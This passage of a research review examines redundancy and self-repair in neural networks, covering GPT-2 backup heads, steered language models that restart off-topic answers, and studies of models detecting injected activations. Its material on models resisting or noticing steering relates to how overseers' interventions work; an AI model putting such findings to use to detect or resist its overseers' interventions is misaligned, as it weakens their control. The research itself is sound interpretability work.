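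McGrath and colleagues' result supports the same argument, because their network tolerated a kind of damage that its developers had never imposed. It also has the same limit as the alga result, which shows that protection can arise without past selection for it, though selection may still have added to the protection in other species.

Another experiment changed the strength of selection directly. In *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*, Montville, Froissart and colleagues (2005) compared populations of a virus that had evolved under two conditions. In one, several viruses usually infected the same cell, so an intact virus could make up for another's defective proteins. In the other, viruses mostly infected cells alone, where no other virus could compensate for their mutations. When lineages from both conditions then accumulated random mutations, those that had evolved in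 shared cells lost more fitness on average. The viruses more exposed to the effects of their own mutations had become more robust, as the adaptive account predicts.

How researchers cause a failure can also determine whether anything compensates for it. In *Genetic Compensation Induced by Deleterious Mutations but Not Gene Knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied a zebrafish gene involved in blood vessel growth. Knocking the gene down, which reduces its product without changing the DNA, caused severe defects, but most fish with a mutation that disabled the gene looked normal. Related genes had become more active in the mutants but not in the knockdowns, and raising the activity of some of these genes rescued the knockdown fish.

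*Genetic Compensation Triggered by Mutant mRNA Degradation*, by El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), traced such responses to the breakdown of faulty RNA, the working copy a cell makes of a gene. Mutants that made no RNA from the gene didn't show the response and had worse defects. The cells were responding to debris from the damaged gene, not to the missing function. Similarly, a later head could respond to the particular value an experimenter inserts and still restore the output, without detecting that anything was missing.

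### Looking for failures on ordinary text

In one decisive experiment, an investigator would run the network without ablation on a large sample of text like its training data and find places where the context supports an answer but the primary head fails to provide it. If the backups exist to cover for such failures, they should contribute more there than in similar places where the primary head works, and their extra contribution should lower the loss. To test the effect on loss, the investigator would hold the backups at their usual output and measure how much the loss rises.

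A fixed coupling complicates the prediction because it also makes a backup contribute more whenever the primary head contributes less. The primary head's output may be low for a good reason, such as when a name isn't the right continuation. A backup with a fixed coupling would still make a name more likely there, which would raise the loss. The comparison therefore has to include both cases where the primary head fails and cases where its output is rightly low. Training could have selected the response for repair only if the loss it prevents in the first kind of case outweighs the loss it adds in the second.

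Gradients could make the test more direct. The loss is an average over tokens, and so is the gradient that maintains a backup's weights, so an investigator can calculate how much of that gradient comes from tokens on which the primary head fails. If removing those tokens left nothing to counteract weight decay, those failures would be keeping the backup in place. This would not show why the backup first formed.

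Wang and colleagues provide a possible starting point. They used their knowledge of the circuit to write passages that mislead GPT-2 small. In one where John gives some milk to Mary, for example, they added the sentence "Mary had a good day", so that both names appear twice. The right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the usual sentences. Mentioning John again instead of Mary did no harm, so the added sentence alone wasn't the cause. Their main results don't cover how the backup heads responded.

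But these sentences may also cause the backups to fail. Name movers and backups seem to rely on the same cues about which name to copy, and a repeated "Mary" disrupts those cues for both. A backup is little use against a failure it shares with the head it replaces. The experiment needs failures that affect the name movers but not the backups, which may be easier to find in varied text than in one type of sentence. Wang and colleagues also note that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, and that parts are more likely to look redundant when a researcher studies only some of the training data.

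### Training twin networks

The other decisive experiment would train pairs of networks that start with the same random weights and read the same text in the same order. One network in each pair would train normally, while the other would train with randomly chosen attention heads disabled on some examples. After training, the investigator would remove the name movers from each network and compare how much the other heads' contributions rise. Testing several pairs with different failure rates would show whether compensation increases with exposure to failure, as the simplified model predicts, or stays the same.

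Neither experiment is enough alone. If the undamaged twin compensates as well as the damaged one, the ability could be a byproduct, or ordinary text and training accidents could already provide enough failures for training to select for repair.

| Account of the backups | Text on which the primary head fails | Twins with and without imposed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Training selected them to cover for failures on ordinary text | They contribute more, and this lowers the loss | Both twins compensate |
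| Dropout or similar damage selected them | They bring little or no benefit | The damaged twin compensates much more |
| Natural dropout selected them | They may bring no benefit once training is over | Both compensate, but less if smaller training steps break fewer components |
| They are a byproduct of another job | They may contribute more, but also where the primary head was right to stay quiet | Both compensate about equally |

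The twins would need careful matching. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the damaged twin will probably predict text less well, so the investigator should also compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the undamaged twin that has the same loss. Damage may also reduce superposition, which could hide an increase in selected repair. The twins' weights will diverge after the first difference between them, so heads with the same number may do different jobs. Different heads became the main suppressor in two GPT-2 models that Dahiya and Blondin studied. The investigator would therefore have to identify heads by what they do and train enough pairs to average out chance differences.

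No one appears to have carried out either experiment in full. Liu and colleagues released the models that come closest to the twins, so a first version would require no new training. It would be a weaker test, because ordinary dropout rarely disables a whole head. These models were also trained on far less text than the official Pythia models, so the investigator would first have to check that they can complete the name sentences.

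## When a model says it is correcting itself

A backup head compensates before the model has written anything, but language models can also correct themselves in words, which looks much more like acting on purpose. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while they pushed its activations towards the topic of body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability, although the push continued at every word. The new answer was much better, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

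If the model had detected a disturbance in its own activations and restarted to overcome it, this would be a good candidate for intentional repair. But it could also have restarted because the text it had just written didn't answer the question.

### How often steered models recover

McKenzie and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's residual stream while it generates text. They took their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, often with a recognisable topic. They used 38 how-to questions, on subjects from adding fractions to folding a fitted sheet. For each response, they picked a random feature unrelated to the question and boosted it at every token. They left out abstract features because models have more trouble recognising steering with those features as abnormal.

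They adjusted the strength of the push for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, because a weak push hardly changes the answer and a strong one produces gibberish. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts at each explicit restart, such as "Let me try again", and scored each attempt for relevance. A correction counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

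Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its score in 3.8%. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their scores in less than 1% of steered responses. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. Vectors derived from random Wikipedia articles produced a similar rate of improvement in Llama-3.3-70B (3.6%), so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

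The models differ in architecture and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It also covers only corrections stated in words, so the judge would miss a smaller model that might drift back to the question without stating a correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that looked for gradual recoveries, but it often reported recovery where a human rater found little or none, so they didn't rely on it.

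### What triggers a restart

Steering changes the model's activations, but it also fills the page with off-topic text, and either could trigger a restart. To separate them, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and gave them to the same model as the start of its own answer, with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. With steering on, it restarted in only 2–3% of responses to the same questions. (This is below the overall 7.4% because long off-topic openings come from responses that the model hadn't corrected early.)

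Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. Steering also seems to interfere with correction, since about 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

This doesn't rule out an internal trigger that works alongside the text. To look for one, an investigator would have to steer the model while its visible text was still on topic.

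| | Text so far is on topic | Text so far is off topic |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | No restarts in 7,892 responses | Restarts in 7.0–13.5% |
| Steering on | Restarts not counted | Restarts in 2–3% |

For a different experiment, McKenzie and colleagues generated text under the empty cell's conditions, but they scored only its relevance. If the model sometimes wrote "wait" there before straying from the question, off-topic text couldn't have caused it to do so in those cases.

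A restart that depends on the text can still be error-correcting control. A driver can keep a car that pulls to the left in its lane by watching the road, without knowing that anything is wrong with the wheels. Similarly, the model may compare what it has written with the question and restart when they don't match. Nobody has tested this directly, but an easy test would be to place the same passage about body positions after a question about probability and after a question about body positions. A model that makes this comparison should restart only after the probability question, while a model that reacts to some oddity in the passage itself should restart after both.

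### How silent compensation differs

The backup heads in GPT-2 small respond within a single forward pass, before the model has produced an answer, so they can't be responding to that answer. A verbal correction takes many forward passes, and the input to each pass includes everything the model has written so far, so the model has access to its own mistake when it writes the correction.

The disturbances differ too, because ablation removes a contribution while steering adds something unwanted that the model has to suppress or override. McKenzie and colleagues also distinguish their effect from the silent Hydra effect.

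Both kinds of recovery could occur in the same response. Later layers might partly cancel the steering vector in every pass, as neighbouring layers in many models partly cancel each other's output. The judge wouldn't count this as a correction, but it might help the model stay on topic after a restart. Evidence that a model corrects itself in words therefore doesn't support the claim that its backup heads are for repair, and finding that those heads serve another function wouldn't explain why the model corrects itself in words.

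### Staying on topic after the restart

Relevant sentences already in a response make further relevant sentences more likely. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much of the recovery this explains, using 447 responses in which Llama-3.3-70B had successfully corrected itself. They gave the steered model an on-topic opening as long as its corrected text and scored what it wrote next. Compared with text written without an opening, this continuation scored 21.8 points higher, and the model's original text after its own correction scored 45.8 points higher. Recent on-topic context thus accounts for about half of the improvement.

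The other half is hard to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be more useful context than an ordinary on-topic passage, or that correcting may engage other mechanisms that resist the steering. They also consider that the model might use the disturbance itself to identify what to suppress.

Selection may also explain some of it. The 447 responses were chosen because their final attempts had improved, so the experiment compares text already known to be relatively good with new continuations that could turn out well or badly. A fairer comparison would keep the corrective sentence, regenerate the rest several times under steering, and include the failures in the average.

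### Features associated with correction

If the model has a mechanism for monitoring its own answers, disabling the mechanism should reduce restarts. To find possible parts of such a mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues paired normal answers with either the right question or a wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these to zero during steering reduced the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. When they disabled random features with similar activity instead, the rate was slightly higher, at 7.9%.

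On 20 new questions, disabling the features again reduced successful corrections, from 5.0% to between 2.9% and 3.8% depending on which of them were disabled. Each condition had about 240 responses, so the number of corrections fell from 12 to between 7 and 9, which only weakly confirms the earlier result.

The features contribute to restarts, but McKenzie and colleagues decline to call them a monitoring circuit. The features' automatic labels are unreliable, and some describe formatting or transitions between ideas. About half of the features are at least as active on relevant answers as on irrelevant ones. Disabling just those that are more active on relevant answers also reduced corrections, which would be unexpected if the features simply detected off-topic text. The features become more active before a restart, but off-topic text also accumulates then, which could explain the increase.

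Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to write "wait, that's not right" without making it better at correcting its answers. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of an answer that strays, followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and a fresh attempt. They trained it only on the part from the acknowledgement onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to stray. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They tested only one training recipe on one small model. Steering the model during training might have taught it to resist, but they didn't do this.

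### Asking models about their own activations

In other experiments, researchers ask models directly whether someone has altered their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. On some trials he added a vector for a word such as "bread", which he calculated by subtracting the model's average activations for other words from its activations for that word.

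Lindsey calls a model's report introspective only if it meets four requirements. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. That dependence must not pass through the model's own written output. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own, not just be inclined to say a word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last requirement.

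At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. The standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. One response that failed for this reason denied detecting anything and described its state as "my typical amphitheaters wait, that's odd", before reporting an injected thought about amphitheatres. This closely resembles the restarts in Llama and may have the same explanation.

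Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-correction. He forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have this effect. Whether the model called the word an accident therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

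This could help explain why steering makes restarts less common. Steering keeps the off-topic concept active, so the model may treat its off-topic sentences as what it meant to write. But the experiments used different models, and a simpler possible explanation is that steering makes further off-topic words more likely than "wait". Models can also recognise inserted text without using earlier activations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models distinguish inserted text from their own better than chance, but sometimes through superficial cues such as style and formatting.

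### How much the models detect

Injecting a vector might simply make a model more likely to say yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that this explained all of the apparent success at yes-or-no detection in the open models it tested, since injections also shifted the answers to unrelated questions. Lindsey had checked for this in Claude Opus 4.1 and found no such shift.

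Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found mixed evidence. For injections at many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At other layers it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, but it still gave some absurd answers. In one setting it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model does detect some injections, but that this detection carries little information about what was injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple".

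A model might also be detecting that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations alone and instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. They add that even a perfect score wouldn't prove self-monitoring. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some activation grew too large could detect injections reliably without representing the model's state as such.

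The detection does have its own mechanism in at least one model, Gemma3-27B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced it to features that respond to injected vectors and suppress a second set of features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". Models acquire the ability during preference training, in which they learn from pairs of better and worse responses. Removing the activation direction that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This mechanism changes what the model reports, but Macar and colleagues didn't test whether it also helps the model correct an answer.

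Dropout is the disturbance most like an ablation. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight open models two sentences, set random activations to zero throughout one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. At high enough dropout rates, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. Over a range of dropout rates, the models still answered simple questions about the content correctly at least 95% of the time, so they weren't just picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question. A model can therefore report random internal damage when asked to compare two sentences, but it may not be able to report the loss of one attention head, which is a much smaller disturbance than dropout in every layer.

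Ferrara (2026) got the opposite result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. He altered activations in eight open models while they worked on standard benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). But a simple classifier trained on the activations identified altered runs with 75.0% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, and a model fine-tuned for the task was almost perfect. The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds and strengths of disturbance and worded the question differently.

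A disturbance can leave traces in a network's activations even when the network has had no training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences processed by a network with random, untrained weights. A classifier identified the sentence from the network's activations 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The traces arise because later positions attend to earlier ones. A trained model that reports the right sentence may have learned only to read such a trace, which is a much narrower ability than inspecting its own computation.

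### Detecting a disturbance without resisting it

Training a model to detect steering can make it less resistant to steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts that weren't in its training data, with no false alarms. Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before the fine-tuning, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points.

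Detection probably didn't cause the extra mistakes. Under strong steering, the original models often produced nonsense, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave that answer. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other training. But the result shows that a model can accurately report a disturbance and do nothing to counter it.

Llama's restarts show the reverse, since the model can correct itself when there is no disturbance in its activations to detect. To repair an internal disturbance intentionally, a model would have to detect the disturbance and correct it because it detected it. No one has yet shown this in a language model.

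### A formal test of intention

Formal definitions of intention ask why an agent chose one action over another. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from an agent with beliefs about what its actions will cause and a utility for each result. Roughly, the agent does *a* with the intention of affecting an outcome O if there is some alternative action *a′* for which

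expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with O fixed at the value it would have had under *a*.

In other words, if the agent could get the outcome without the action, it would have no reason to prefer the action. The full definition also handles actions with several intended outcomes. Ward and colleagues build on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour.

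Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1 to an on-topic answer and a penalty of 0.1 to restarting. If restarting leads to an on-topic answer half the time and carrying on does so 5% of the time, restarting has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and carrying on has 0.05, so the model restarts. Now suppose the answer will be as relevant as a restart would have made it even if the model carries on. Carrying on then has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for restarting. The model would carry on in this case, so it was restarting in the first case in order to get back on topic.

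A second model might value only text that resembles its training data, where people who have strayed from a question often write "wait". For this model, restarting could be worth 0.4 and carrying on 0.05, however the answer turns out. It would restart even if carrying on were guaranteed to produce a relevant answer, so a relevant answer wasn't what it intended. Both models would restart in the same situations in every experiment McKenzie and colleagues ran.

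The missing test is whether the steered model still restarts when the reader will get a correct answer anyway. An investigator could tell the model in some trials that an editor will replace its response with a correct answer before anyone reads it, and in others that the editor will only fix the spelling. If the model restarts so that the reader gets a relevant answer, it should restart less often in the first case. Restarting would need to have a drawback, such as using up a strict word limit, because otherwise even a model with that intention might restart just as often.

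Successful corrections are so rare that the test would need thousands of responses, but a different prompt could reduce that number. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses instead of 7.4%. That increase isn't itself evidence of intention, since the instruction may have just made restart phrases more likely. Promising the model an editor has a similar weakness, because the model might have learned that people take less care when someone else will check their work.

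In a second test, the investigator could block phrases such as "wait" and "let me try again" by lowering the logits of their tokens, and see whether the model finds another way back to the question. A model that aims at a relevant answer should do so more often than one that has only learned to write restart phrases. Neither test would prove that the model has beliefs and utilities, because the definition assumes them.

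The definition is even harder to apply to silent compensation. A model writing a response can carry on or start again, and an investigator can tell it what will happen in each case. But a backup head has no alternatives to choose between, and there is no obvious way to give it a belief that the right name will be restored without its contribution.
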